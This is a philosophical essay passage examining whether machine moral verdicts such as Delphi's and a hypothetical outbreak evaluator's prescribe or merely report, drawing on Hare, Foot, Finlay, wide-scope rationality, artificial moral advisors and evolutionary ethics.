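The best-known critique of Delphi applies a view of moral judgment much like Hare's to machines. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) first suppose, for the sake of argument, that Delphi's corpus is a representative sample of people's moral judgments. It might then be useful for descriptive ethics, the study of what moral views people hold, although its makers would have to justify it by comparison with surveys, ethnographies and experiments.

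Delphi, however, goes beyond its corpus by judging any situation that someone types in. Talat and colleagues argue that a moral judgment is inherently a prescription because it ranks possible states of the world by how desirable they are. They conclude that a model that generates such judgments necessarily creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend.

They then consider conflicting judgments, which are data in a description of moral opinion but a defect in a norm, because nobody can follow a rule that both permits and forbids the same act. Averaging the judgments doesn't solve the problem. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their mean guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check with a scale. Moral questions have no comparable check, and a majority can be prejudiced. Talat and colleagues mention the hostility to Roma people that most of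 the population shares in some parts of Europe.

The argument is weakest where it moves from moral judgments to Delphi's output. Even if every moral judgment prescribes, a prediction of one need not, just as a lawyer who predicts a conviction isn't delivering a verdict. This is true even when the situation is new, since pollsters also estimate opinion in districts they never visited. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) make a similar objection to eleven papers, including those on Delphi. They argue that researchers who claim to be doing descriptive or applied ethics end up providing normative judgments when they use their models "to predict (or judge) new, unseen situations". But their objection depends on whether the model is predicting or judging, which are different activities.

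Talat and colleagues' point about disagreement holds up better. When opinion is divided, a single answer describes it poorly and also looks like a ruling. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with standard questionnaires from moral psychology and found that its answers resembled the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. They also report that an early version of Delphi answered the query "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later one answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal. The poll asked about law, not morality, but it leaves little doubt that people disagree, and neither answer conveys that. Delphi's label "discretionary" wouldn't have conveyed it either, because many people on both sides deny that abortion is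 a matter for individual discretion.

### The missing "people think"

Most of Delphi's answers are prescriptive as printed, by its creators' own distinction, because they leave out "people think". A reader can easily add those words to "it's good", the answer for "helping a friend". It is harder to add them to "No, we should", the answer to "we should not pay women and men equally". A pollster would report how many people agreed with that claim rather than reject it herself. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi to contradict people by semi-automatically reversing crowdworkers' rules of thumb, which produced claims such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and teaching the model to reject the reversed versions.

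The best reply is that the context can supply the missing words. Hare noted that when an actor says "it is raining outside", nobody takes him to believe it, because everyone understands that actors don't vouch for what they say on stage. A colleague told Hare that this convention is so strong that actors who discover a real fire backstage have to shout something other than "Fire!" A clear label on a research demonstration could have the same effect. Readers already do much of this interpretation without a label. Delphi gives the answer "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee if you're Mormon and for drinking coffee if you're pregnant, and most people would take the first answer as a statement of a religious rule and the second as health advice.

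So the missing "people think" doesn't settle the matter by itself. But the reply fails in several situations:

- **The reader doesn't know that Delphi reports opinion, or whose.** A person can't supply "American crowdworkers think" if she has never heard of the crowdworkers.
- **She has asked for guidance.** On Hare's account of telling, "you shouldn't" is then a complete answer, and she needs a good reason to hear it as news about other people.
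- **The answer leaves its setting.** Someone may post it as a screenshot, or feed it to another program. Researchers have already used Delphi to steer software agents towards social norms in interactive stories, and an agent that receives only the label "bad" can't add "people think" to it.
- **The makers grade the system by what people ought to think.** Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and measured how far its predictions diverged from the expected answers. They acknowledge that this is a prescriptive standard. An accurate report of a prejudiced crowd would fail the test.

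Delphi's creators also left some doubt about what they were checking. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique by Talat and colleagues, three of them marked some of Delphi's outputs as "approximately correct", including the one about coffee in pregnancy. They may have meant that Delphi had correctly predicted what people say about pregnant women drinking coffee, or that pregnant women shouldn't drink it.

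### Seventy to thirty

Jiang and colleagues call the objection about conflicting opinions "philosophically mistaken". They say that a finished moral theory has to be consistent but can be developed from judgments that conflict. Moral philosophers commonly start with intuitions they know to be inconsistent and use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which they compare particular judgments with general principles and revise whichever seems less secure until all of them are consistent.

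Jiang and colleagues are correct about the inputs. But philosophers use this method to find out what is right, and a survey researcher doesn't need to make her respondents agree with one another. By defending a purely descriptive system this way, Jiang and colleagues therefore come close to conceding that it has some other purpose. They also admit that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way these philosophical theories require.

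Fraser and colleagues found many unresolved inconsistencies in Delphi's verdicts. On a questionnaire about utilitarianism, Delphi rejected every item that justified harming some people for a greater good. Yet when they described a runaway streetcar about to kill five workers, Delphi approved of diverting it onto a track where it would kill one. It also disagreed both with the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and with the claim that such an action may be wrong. People are inconsistent too, but Fraser and colleagues quote another critic who rejects that excuse because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy."

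Delphi's creators could avoid much of the trouble with single answers by having it report how opinion divides. Fraser and colleagues then ask what use the figures would be. Suppose 70% of annotators think an action right, 30% think it wrong, and the system is meant to direct a machine's behaviour. The machine could follow the majority, refuse to act because so many people object, or act seven times out of ten. Whoever programs the machine has to choose among such rules, and the percentages give no reason to prefer one over another.

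Following the majority would sometimes be plainly wrong. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online study that asked people whom a self-driving car should hit, most respondents preferred that it hit business executives rather than homeless people, and overweight people rather than athletes. Fraser and colleagues accept this as a descriptive morality, "but surely not one that should be programmed into an AI ...".

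Reporting the split thus answers the complaint that Delphi lays down norms, but the machine still has no instructions. Similarly, if a poll found that 70% of residents approved of sealing the quarter, the councillors would know more about the town but would still have to decide how much weight to give the other 30%, especially if most of that 30% lived inside the quarter.

### Whether a machine can prescribe at all

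Hare's theory is awkward to apply to a machine. On the reconstruction in *Logic Fact and representation*, a speaker prescribes only if he intends to tell someone to make something the case. The sadistic schoolmaster meets that condition, but the outbreak evaluator doesn't because it has no intentions. It therefore can't use the word "moral" to prescribe, even insincerely, whatever the word means.

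This helps the maker less than he might hope, because reporting may also require a speaker. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing and the agents it interacts with can impose sanctions on it. They add the second condition because assertion is a social practice with norms. A language model without fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) fails the first condition, but one fine-tuned for correctness may meet it. The outbreak evaluator arguably meets it too, since its maker built it to classify plans by deaths. But nobody can penalise the evaluator in a way that would matter to it. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the evaluator neither prescribes nor reports, so the maker's claim that it only reports is also false.

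*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes a debate in which some hold that language models can't genuinely perform speech acts (things people do with words, such as asserting, ordering and promising) and others hold that they can only make assertions. The maker of a machine that gives moral verdicts would welcome the second view. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) summarises a different position, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They think it inappropriate for language systems to express feelings, because the systems have no inner psychology. They also object to the systems making commitments, because they can't follow through, and declarations such as legal rulings, because they lack the authority. They don't list telling people what to do, but their objection to expressing feelings would cover calling an act moral if expressivists are right that this expresses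 an attitude.

Some of this disagreement may be about labels. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that anyone who thinks assertion requires beliefs can call a chatbot's output "quasi-assertion", and that this wouldn't show that the communication is inhuman. By analogy, "you shouldn't" from Delphi might be a quasi-prescription, replacing an adviser's answer when there is no adviser. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong reasons both for and against thinking that chatbots assert, and Marsili argues that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. Even *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* accepts that people can use these outputs to acquire true beliefs.

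A sign reading "Keep off the grass" has no intentions either, yet park visitors readily see it as a prescription because the park authority put it there. Butlin and Viebahn likewise discuss how people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most researchers who have worked on the question assign responsibility for a chatbot's utterances to its owners, but objects that people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots unless they attribute the utterances to the chatbots themselves.

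That objection has little force against the outbreak evaluator, which nobody converses with. Its maker wrote the rule and chose the word "moral" before the staff member entered any plan. If he meant the word as an endorsement, he issued something like the mistress's standing order, and the verdict applies that order to the quarter. The council could also issue the order by adopting survival as its standard. If neither has done so, the verdict prescribes nothing, just as a remark that the stairs are dirty prescribes nothing in a house with no rule about cleaning.

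It is harder to find anyone who prescribes through Delphi, so a user who disagrees with its "you shouldn't" has nobody to argue with. The crowdworkers judged particular situations, but they don't control, or even know about, the verdicts the model now derives from their work. Delphi's creators say they don't endorse its use for human decisions. Talat and colleagues observe that Delphi purports to be the voice of the people but isn't the voice of any particular person or organisation.

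## The view that the verdict binds only those who share the goal

The outbreak verdict may matter only to people who share the goal, just as a train timetable matters only to people who want to go somewhere by train. On this view, "moral: promotes survival" bears on what a councillor ought to do only if she wants the residents to live. That would explain why the verdict seems to be more than a report even if nobody has prescribed anything.

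### Kant's distinction and Foot's doubt

Immanuel Kant divided imperatives, roughly statements about what someone ought to do, into hypothetical and categorical. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something a person wants or might want, while a categorical one presents it as necessary in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT" as a hypothetical example and "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" as a categorical one. Both contain an "if", but only the first mentions a goal.

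Kant held that moral requirements are categorical, and even philosophers who reject most of his ethics have tended to agree. Foot argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that nobody had shown this to be true.

She admits that Kant seems right about how people talk. If we advise a traveller to take a certain train because we think he is going home, we take the advice back when we learn he is going elsewhere. We don't take back a moral "should" when we learn that the person has no interest in what it would achieve. A councillor can't refute "you ought to protect the residents" by saying that he doesn't care about them.

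But rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want. The rule that a person should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't say "Sorry, I was mistaken" on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet the member may have no reason to obey. So a "should" can apply to someone without giving him a reason to act. Kant's followers think that a moral "should" also always gives a reason, but Foot found an illegitimate assumption in every argument for this that she knew.

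Foot examined the idea that we "have to" be moral, looking for what might make morality binding. A man has to go along if strong men are dragging him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it, and a nurse has to make her rounds as long as she accepts her role. But morality isn't supposed to depend on force, penalties or a role that one could give up. Foot suspected that talk of its "binding force" reflects how strictly we teach it. People may feel bound by morality when they aren't, just as they can feel as if they are falling when they aren't.

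Philippa Foot wrote that someone who sees no reason to obey morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He needn't be irrational either, since she counts an action as irrational only if it somehow defeats the agent's own purposes. Much of her argument depends on that definition, which a Kantian would reject, so she mostly shifts the burden of proof to Kant's followers rather than refuting them.

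Foot didn't think her conclusion would destroy morality. A person who helps others because she cares about their suffering is charitable, whether or not she believes in a duty to care. During the siege of Leningrad, the city's defence depended on its citizens happening to be devoted to it, and this didn't seem to trouble them. Foot suggested that moral people could likewise think of themselves as volunteers. She later rejected the comparison with etiquette, according to the Women in Parenthesis teaching guide *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (2021), and came to base morality on the kind of creatures humans are.

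Philippa Foot's 1972 argument suggests a careful version of this view. The verdict applies to the vote of a councillor who is indifferent to the goal as much as to anyone else's, but he may have no reason to care about the verdict.

### The end that goes unsaid

Stephen Finlay goes further than Foot and ties every "ought" to an end. On his end-relational theory, "you ought to do X" means roughly that X is the best way to bring about some end, where "best" means only "most likely to succeed". According to a review of his book *Confusion of Tongues* in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, he treats "good" similarly, so that a good thing has properties that make it more likely to contribute to the ends people are talking about.

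His definition of "ought" uses conditional probability. Suppose a man wants to kill his rival without anyone finding out. Poison would achieve this with a probability of 0.8 and a gun with a probability of 0.2. How likely the man is to choose either weapon is beside the point, so Finlay's method is to treat the options as equally likely, at 0.5 each, and then to suppose that the end has come about. The probability that he used poison is now

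(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

That is higher than the figure for the gun, so to kill undetected, he ought to use poison. It isn't true that he *must* use it, because that would mean every way of succeeding in his circumstances involves poison, and the gun might work. Someone can accept all this and still find the murder appalling.

The outbreak verdict has no definite end until someone specifies whose survival is meant. Sealing the quarter raises a randomly chosen resident's chance of survival from 94% to 97%, so for the sake of her survival, the council ought to seal it. But if she lives inside the quarter and sealing it raises her risk, then for the sake of her survival, the council ought not to. The evaluator has also compared sealing the quarter only with doing nothing. If a vaccination campaign would cut the deaths to 10, sealing the quarter still promotes survival, but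 it is no longer what the council ought to do for the sake of survival.

People usually leave the end out when they say what someone ought to do. In one of Finlay's examples, someone asks what Max should do if he is trying to evade arrest and is told that Max ought to mingle with the crowd. Nobody needs to add "in order to evade arrest". A moral "ought" is harder to explain when the speaker addresses people who may not share any relevant end. Finlay answers that by leaving the end out, the speaker talks as if everyone present already cared about it. When this is plainly false, they understand him to be demanding that they care. A father does something similar when he tells a belching child that nobody in this family belches at the table. The moral claim sounds unconditional because of how the speaker uses it, but its meaning still includes an end.

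Suppose the evaluator returned only "moral". On Finlay's account, the councillors would look for an end that everyone in the room urgently shares, and anyone who didn't share it would probably hear a demand. Naming the end, as "promotes survival" does, should prevent this. But Finlay accepts that a phrase like "in order to evade arrest" sometimes limits an "ought" and sometimes explains it, and he thinks the explanatory reading is slightly more natural when the phrase comes last, which is where the evaluator puts its criterion. A councillor could easily read the verdict as "sealing the quarter is moral, and the reason is that it promotes survival", which is an unconditional claim with a reason attached. Putting the criterion first, as in "For survival: seal", would make the verdict harder to misread.

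The theory has difficulties. "Innocent people ought not to suffer" seems to say something important, but it is a tautology if its end is that innocent people don't suffer. Finlay replies that people might say it to make a demand rather than to inform anyone. He also imagines that Cepheus, a king in Greek myth, has only two ends, saving his kingdom and saving his daughter, and must sacrifice one. If Cepheus asks which he ought to choose, Finlay's theory implies there is no answer and he can only decide. Finlay accepts this, but councillors torn between lives and liberty would surely think they could get the answer wrong. *The End‐Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons* adds that the theory can't explain certain apparent entailments between what someone ought to do and the weight of her reasons.

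### A murderer's choice of weapon

The example of the man with the poison also raises a problem for the simple claim that a verdict binds whoever shares its goal. Let G stand for "he has the goal of killing his rival undetected" and X for "he uses poison". O(…) means "it ought to be the case that …", and an arrow means "if … then". Philosophers have proposed several ways to formalize the claim that if he has the goal, he ought to use poison.

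In the narrow-scope form, G → O(X), the "ought" covers only the use of poison. The man has the goal, so by modus ponens (inferring B from "if A then B" and A), he ought to poison his rival. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion, even though the facts about poison are correct. Way describes the general problem in *Instrumental Rationality*: it is natural to think that people ought to take the means to their ends, yet they ought not to when doing so would be wicked or crazy.

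In the wide-scope form, O(G → X), the "ought" covers the whole conditional. The man can comply by using poison or by giving up the goal, so having the goal doesn't imply that he ought to use poison. That would follow only if he also ought to have the goal, written O(G), and he ought not to have it.

The third option attaches the end to the "ought". If *g* is the rival's undetected death, then O*g*(X) means "in order that *g* comes about, he ought to use poison". This is Finlay's kind of claim. The claim holds whether or not the man wants his rival dead, and a detective could use it to work out where to look.

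| Form | In words | If he has the goal, ought he to use poison? |
|---|---|---|
| G → O(X) | If he has the goal, he ought to use poison | Yes |
| O(G → X) | He ought to make it true that if he has the goal, he uses poison | Not necessarily, since he can give up the goal |
| O*g*(X) | For that end, he ought to use poison | Only relative to that end |

Some logicians use a conditional "ought" that doesn't break down into an "if" and a separate "ought", written O(X/G), "given G, it ought to be that X". *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* says that the logics of this operator divide over two rules for deriving a plain "ought" from it. Factual detachment goes from O(X/G) and G to O(X), which again implies that the murderer ought to use poison. Deontic detachment requires O(G) instead of G. Under that rule, "given that the council aims at survival, it ought to seal the quarter" yields a plain "ought" only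 if the council ought to aim at survival, and the evaluator doesn't address whether it ought to.

### Giving up the goal

John Broome, one of the main defenders of wide scope, gives an example that shows why we need some requirement here, even if it isn't the narrow one. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. All his beliefs are true, but he is clearly irrational. The wide-scope requirement explains why, because it requires him to go through the window, stop intending to live, or stop believing that the window is the only way out, and he does none of these.

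Applied to the council, this is weaker than the view that the verdict binds those who share the goal. Suppose a councillor intends to keep deaths as low as possible and believes that this requires voting to seal the quarter, but refuses to do so. She is incoherent, but she can become coherent by abandoning her intention. The combination of attitudes binds her, and the verdict supplies only one of them, the belief.

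The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes several difficulties, including a case where the murderer is so obsessed that he can't give up his goal, and can't doubt that poison is the only way to achieve it. He can then comply only by intending to use poison. If people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, he ought to intend to use it. Kieran Setiya develops this objection from Greenspan's work. Michael Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who can't revise his ends isn't governing himself in that area, so he no longer has that reason to be coherent there.

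Mark Schroeder and others object that the wide-scope formula treats all ways of becoming coherent as equally good. The councillor could satisfy the requirement by talking herself out of her belief that the sealing would save lives. That seems worse than voting for the sealing or changing her goal, but the formula gives no reason to say so.

### "If you want X, you have to do Y"

In *Why 'Ought' Detaches*, Silk (2014) argues that people who say "if you want to kill him undetected, you ought to use poison" don't mean the wide-scope claim, O(G → X). The arrow makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. Nobody in a morally ideal world wants to murder, so every conditional beginning "if he wants to murder his rival" is true there. On the wide-scope reading, "if he wants to murder his rival undetected, he ought to do it in front of witnesses" is therefore as true as the sentence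 about poison. Silk's own example involves medieval torture and thumbscrews. His argument is only about what such sentences mean, and he allows that rationality may still impose wide-scope requirements.

He also thinks that the wide-scope reading blocks too many inferences. His example is a visitor to Chicago who hears that she ought to take Michigan Avenue if she wants to reach the Hancock Building. She does want to reach it, so she can conclude that she ought to take Michigan Avenue. An adequate account has to explain why her inference sounds fine and the murderer's doesn't.

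Silk looks for the explanation in a standard linguistic account, due largely to Angelika Kratzer. On this account, "ought" has one core meaning, which is roughly about what happens in the best of the relevant possibilities. An "if" clause narrows the possibilities, and the context determines what counts as best, which may be what serves someone's aims or what morality requires. "He ought to use poison" can then be true in view of the man's aims and false in view of morality. When we hear it as a bare conclusion, we naturally judge it by morality. The Michigan Avenue example involves no such conflict, because taking that route isn't morally wrong. Finlay, in *‘Ought’: Out of Order*, regards Kratzer's ranking of possibilities as a mistake, at least for normative words, and thinks that appealing to the end makes the ranking unnecessary.

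Silk notes that "You ought to take Michigan Avenue" sounds odd out of the blue, and that people naturally ask where to, or for what purpose. Hardly anyone would ask what "moral" was for, because the word seems to imply a purpose already. A councillor who reads "moral" on the screen may therefore not notice that the evaluator has tied it to survival alone.

"Have to" is also stronger than "ought." "If you want to keep deaths to 30, you have to seal the quarter" means that nothing else would work, which the evaluator hasn't checked. And an "if you want" sentence can give advice on resisting a want, as in "If you want a cigarette, you ought to chew gum," rather than a means of satisfying it.

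### Three councillors

Suppose three councillors, Moss, Hale and Reid, read the verdict. Moss wants as many residents as possible to live. Hale is leaving for a job abroad on Friday and doesn't care what happens to the town. Reid wants nobody to have to stay away from a dying relative.

Moss learns that sealing the quarter serves her goal better than doing nothing. If no other plan does better, she can conclude that for the sake of survival, the council ought to seal it. She still can't conclude, without that qualification, that the council ought to seal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the flight would cost more than the job would pay. Presumably she ought not to fly, even though flying would get her there. Sealing the quarter might likewise sacrifice too much of something else Moss values.

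Hale learns the same fact, but it gives him no reason to act. If Foot was right, he can vote to leave the quarter open without being irrational, though other people may call him a villain. The verdict might still matter to him because of another goal. If he needs a reference from the mayor, who wants the quarter sealed, he has a motive to vote to seal it, but he would have the same motive if the evaluator had got its figures wrong.

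Reid can accept that the council ought to seal the quarter if the goal is survival, and ought not to if the goal is keeping families together. These claims don't contradict each other, because they concern different goals. But like most people with a competing goal, Reid probably also wants the residents to survive. She has to decide how many deaths sealing the quarter would need to prevent to justify separating families, and a verdict based on a single criterion covers only one side of that comparison.

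### Whether having a goal gives a reason

This leaves open whether Moss's desire for the residents to live gives her a reason to vote for the sealing. It does on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire-based theory, which holds that people have reason to do what would best satisfy their strongest present desires for things they want for their own sake. On a value-based theory, people's reasons depend on what is valuable, whether or not they want it.

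The desire-based theory has the awkward consequence that a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war ought to form the intention to press a button he knows would start one. A milder theory would say only that he has *some* reason to press it. Schroeder offers a defence that could help here, which is that saying a would-be tyrant has a reason to kill his rival may sound odd because other reasons outweigh it so heavily that nobody would bother to mention it. This is possible, but someone could say the same about a reason that didn't exist.

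James Dreier gives another argument for the special status of goals. He adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts "if A then B", accepts A, and still won't accept B. It doesn't help to add the premise that B must be true if the others are, because he won't apply that premise either. Similarly, a councillor might want to save lives, agree that only the sealing will save them, and see nothing in this to affect her vote. Giving her the further goal of doing whatever serves her goals wouldn't help, because she would treat it the same way. Dreier infers that nobody can respond to reasons without reasoning from ends to means, and that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". The encyclopedia convincingly objects that even if someone needs this ability to respond to any reason, that doesn't determine which reasons there are.

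Goals seem to make a difference when nothing else settles the choice. Someone who ought to take one of several equally good cans of beans from a shelf doesn't have to take the one on the left, but some philosophers think that once she intends to take it, her intention gives her more reason to take that can than any other. Similarly, the traveller in Foot's example has a reason to catch a particular train because he has decided to go home, though he could just as well have decided to go elsewhere.

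The survival of 30 people isn't like a can of beans, and we can test this by changing the criterion. Suppose an evaluator returned "moral: promotes the mayor's revenge". If sharing the goal were enough, this verdict would bind the mayor's vengeful friends just as the outbreak verdict binds Moss. It is much more natural to say that it gives them no good reason to do anything. The outbreak verdict seems to bind Moss because survival is worth wanting, not simply because she wants it. If so, Hale has the same reason to vote for the sealing and is ignoring it.

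### An advisor that starts from the user's values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a machine that takes its goals from its user. They argue that people often fail by their own standards. For example, someone who cares about the environment may throw her cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. Governments imposed military quarantines during outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s, but not for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death.

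The user would tell the advisor her values or answer questions that let it infer them. It would then gather facts, compare the options and recommend the one that best fits her values, perhaps with a ranking of the rest. It would recommend one restaurant to a person who cares about animals and a different one to a person who cares about fair wages. In an epidemic, it would estimate the likely spread of the disease and look for the most effective policy that respects requirements such as privacy and autonomy as far as possible.

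Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows all the non-moral facts and judges them consistently and without bias. Firth's observer gives the same judgments for everyone, but the advisor's judgments depend on the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that its "you ought to do x" could always be rewritten as "if *these* are your principles then you ought to do *x*", which is a hypothetical imperative with the user's principles as the goal. The short version leaves the principles out, so a user who entered them long ago might hear it as unconditional.

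The proposal also lets the user change her goals, as the wide-scope view does. Someone who tells the advisor that she is a utilitarian may learn that she ought to give most of her income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu expect her either to give more than she had planned or to decide that utilitarianism demands too much. Either response would bring her principles and intuitions closer together, as reflective equilibrium requires. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which describes a recent system built from several language models, treats Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal as the foundational model. Other researchers prefer "Socratic" advisors, which ask questions to help people reflect.

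The murderer's problem becomes a practical one when an advisor takes its goals from the user. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that such an advisor would work equally well with the criteria "of a saint or a psychopath", so they propose "moral filters" to restrict which values a user can enter. A panel of moral experts could help set the filters, which might, for example, prevent the advisor from ever recommending killing or stealing. Within those limits users could choose freely, and a Catholic could pick a version set up by Catholic experts.

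The filters don't follow from the idea that a verdict binds only those who share its goal. The psychopath doesn't share the goal of protecting life, but the advisor would apply that goal to him anyway. Giubilini and Savulescu defend this on political grounds, arguing that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life against people who reject them, and can do so without first proving that morality is objective. They also don't think relativism is defensible, and they regard an advisor that starts from each user's values as a first step away from it.

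They admit that a ban on recommending killing would sometimes block good advice, since killing can be justified in defence of others. They consider such cases rare and think users who know about the limitation would be no worse off than without the advisor. But the town's decision could be one of those cases. If sealing the quarter would cause some people inside to die, the programmers would have to decide whether that counts as killing before the advisor could recommend it, even to a council that wanted only to save as many lives as possible.

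## The view that survival is a goal no one can set aside

A verdict of "moral: promotes the mayor's revenge" seems to bind nobody, because people can set revenge aside as a goal. Survival may be a goal that no one can set aside. If so, "moral: promotes survival" gives everyone a reason to act, including Hale, the councillor who is leaving on Friday and doesn't care what happens to the town. The maker would then have found a criterion that is purely factual and still binding.

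### Evolution as a source of goals

Evolutionary ethics tries to base morality on natural selection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics*, its standard would count an action as good if it makes long-term survival more likely and bad if it makes survival less likely. The outbreak evaluator's criterion is nearly the same but easier to apply, because it only requires counting deaths in one outbreak, and nobody knows how to tell whether an action will ensure survival in the long term.

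The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer is the best-known defender of this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, he thought evolution was heading towards a greater "totality of life", which people would reach in peaceful societies whose members helped one another. He concluded that conduct serving this end was the highest kind. That conclusion follows only if the end evolution is heading towards is good, and Darwin's theory can't support this premise because natural selection isn't directed towards any end. Thomas Huxley objected that thieves and murderers follow nature just as much as philanthropists do.

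Spencer also offers less support on survival than he seems to, because he treats it as a means to happiness, which the outbreak evaluator doesn't measure. In *Good and Bad Conduct* (1879), he admits that people who call life-preserving acts good are making "an assumption of extreme significance", namely that life is worth living. Pessimists and optimists disagree about whether life brings more pleasure than pain, but both judge it by how it feels. Spencer concludes that people should preserve life "only supposing that life brings more happiness than misery". The one alternative he could imagine was that a god had made people in order to enjoy their suffering, and he called those who believed this devil-worshippers.

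Later writers dropped the idea of progress but kept the idea of adaptation. The biologist Edward O. Wilson argued in 1975 that natural selection had produced the emotions philosophers consult to work out what is good. Even if he was right, and people protect one another's lives because their ancestors did better that way, this gives nobody an evident reason to go on doing it. When male lions take over a pride, they tend to kill cubs that aren't theirs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if men had a similar tendency for similar evolutionary reasons, that would be no argument that they ought to act on it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a rational agent can always ask whether to exercise a trait or resist it, whatever its origin. A councillor who learned that her concern for the residents was an adaptation could ask this too. To answer, she would have to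 think about what is good about saving lives, which she could do without any biology.

The biology doesn't single out survival either. Natural selection favours traits that spread copies of the genes behind them. Such traits often keep an organism alive and healthy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics* explains that they do so only when that helps the genes to spread. A councillor who took her evolved function as a guide would start by asking which side of the barrier her children were on, not by comparing 30 with 60.

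### An engineer's "ought"

Roger Dearnaley, the LessWrong writer who left a premise "as an exercise for the reader", had earlier tried to trace the origin of "ought" in his essay *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*. He observes that physics and chemistry describe nothing that has goals, while psychology is full of them, so goals must appear somewhere in between, and he places them in biology. Natural selection produces organisms that act as if they were pursuing their own survival and reproduction. In social animals, it also produces shared expectations about how group members should treat one another, and members tend to turn hostile when another behaves unfairly.

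This is a reasonable account of how creatures came to want things and to have a word like "ought". Dearnaley concedes that he has "lost (or at least not explained)" the sense of "ought" that carries normative authority, and that what remains is a prediction about which strategies evolution is likely to find. He sets the question of authority aside because he considers it irrelevant to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) and himself unqualified to answer it. He keeps the "ought" that engineers use when they say they ought to choose a certain beam for a bridge, without stating the goal that the bridge not collapse in the first high wind.

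That is a hypothetical imperative, so the essay really supports the view that a verdict binds people who share its goal. Dearnaley expects some readers to complain that he has only redefined "ought" to fit with "is". He replies that he may have shown which meanings of "ought" Hume's argument separates from "is", and is choosing to use the rest. This is fair as long as he keeps to those meanings. But he ends by calling a special role for evolved beings in ethics "not just entirely justified, but inevitable". An engineer can justify a beam by pointing to the design goal. To justify the goal itself, Dearnaley would need either a further goal or the kind of authority he has given up.

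### Cooperation as the function of morality

Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, also compares ethics to building bridges, but he makes cooperation the goal. He argues that people's moral intuitions come from a psychological system adapted to the problem of getting self-interested organisms to cooperate. If morality has that function, engineers can assess an ethics algorithm by how well it solves this problem. One such algorithm decides what a self-driving car does in an unavoidable crash. Leben thinks some solutions are objectively better than others, regardless of culture, and that machines might surpass people in finding them. He is wary of training machines on human judgments, because the machines would pick up our habit of favouring relatives and familiar people.

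He thinks the best solution is the maximin principle, which he draws from the political philosopher John Rawls. It selects the action that makes the lowest value for anyone affected as high as possible. This can conflict with the survival criterion. Suppose the quarter has 100 residents, and everyone in town has a 94% chance of living if the council does nothing. If the council seals the quarter, 30 people are expected to die, 20 of them inside it. The residents' chance of living drops to 80%, while everyone else's rises to almost 99%. The outbreak evaluator approves of the plan. An evaluator that applied maximin to people's chances of survival would reject it, because the lowest chance in town falls from 94% to 80%. Two makers who both appealed to the evolved function of morality could therefore give the council opposite verdicts.

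If Leben is right about which algorithm best supports cooperation, that algorithm's choices are correct by the standard of cooperation. Most people have good reason to care about that standard, since they need other people's help. But in Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus asks why the strong, who don't need help, should accept the golden rule, and the story of how morality evolved doesn't give them a reason.

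Leben says that readers who doubt that ethics is about cooperation can think of his book as "cooperation for robots" instead. The new title would make no difference to the engineers, because each algorithm would still make the same choices. But a robot's owner could no longer infer from the label that the robot had done the right thing.

### Natural goodness

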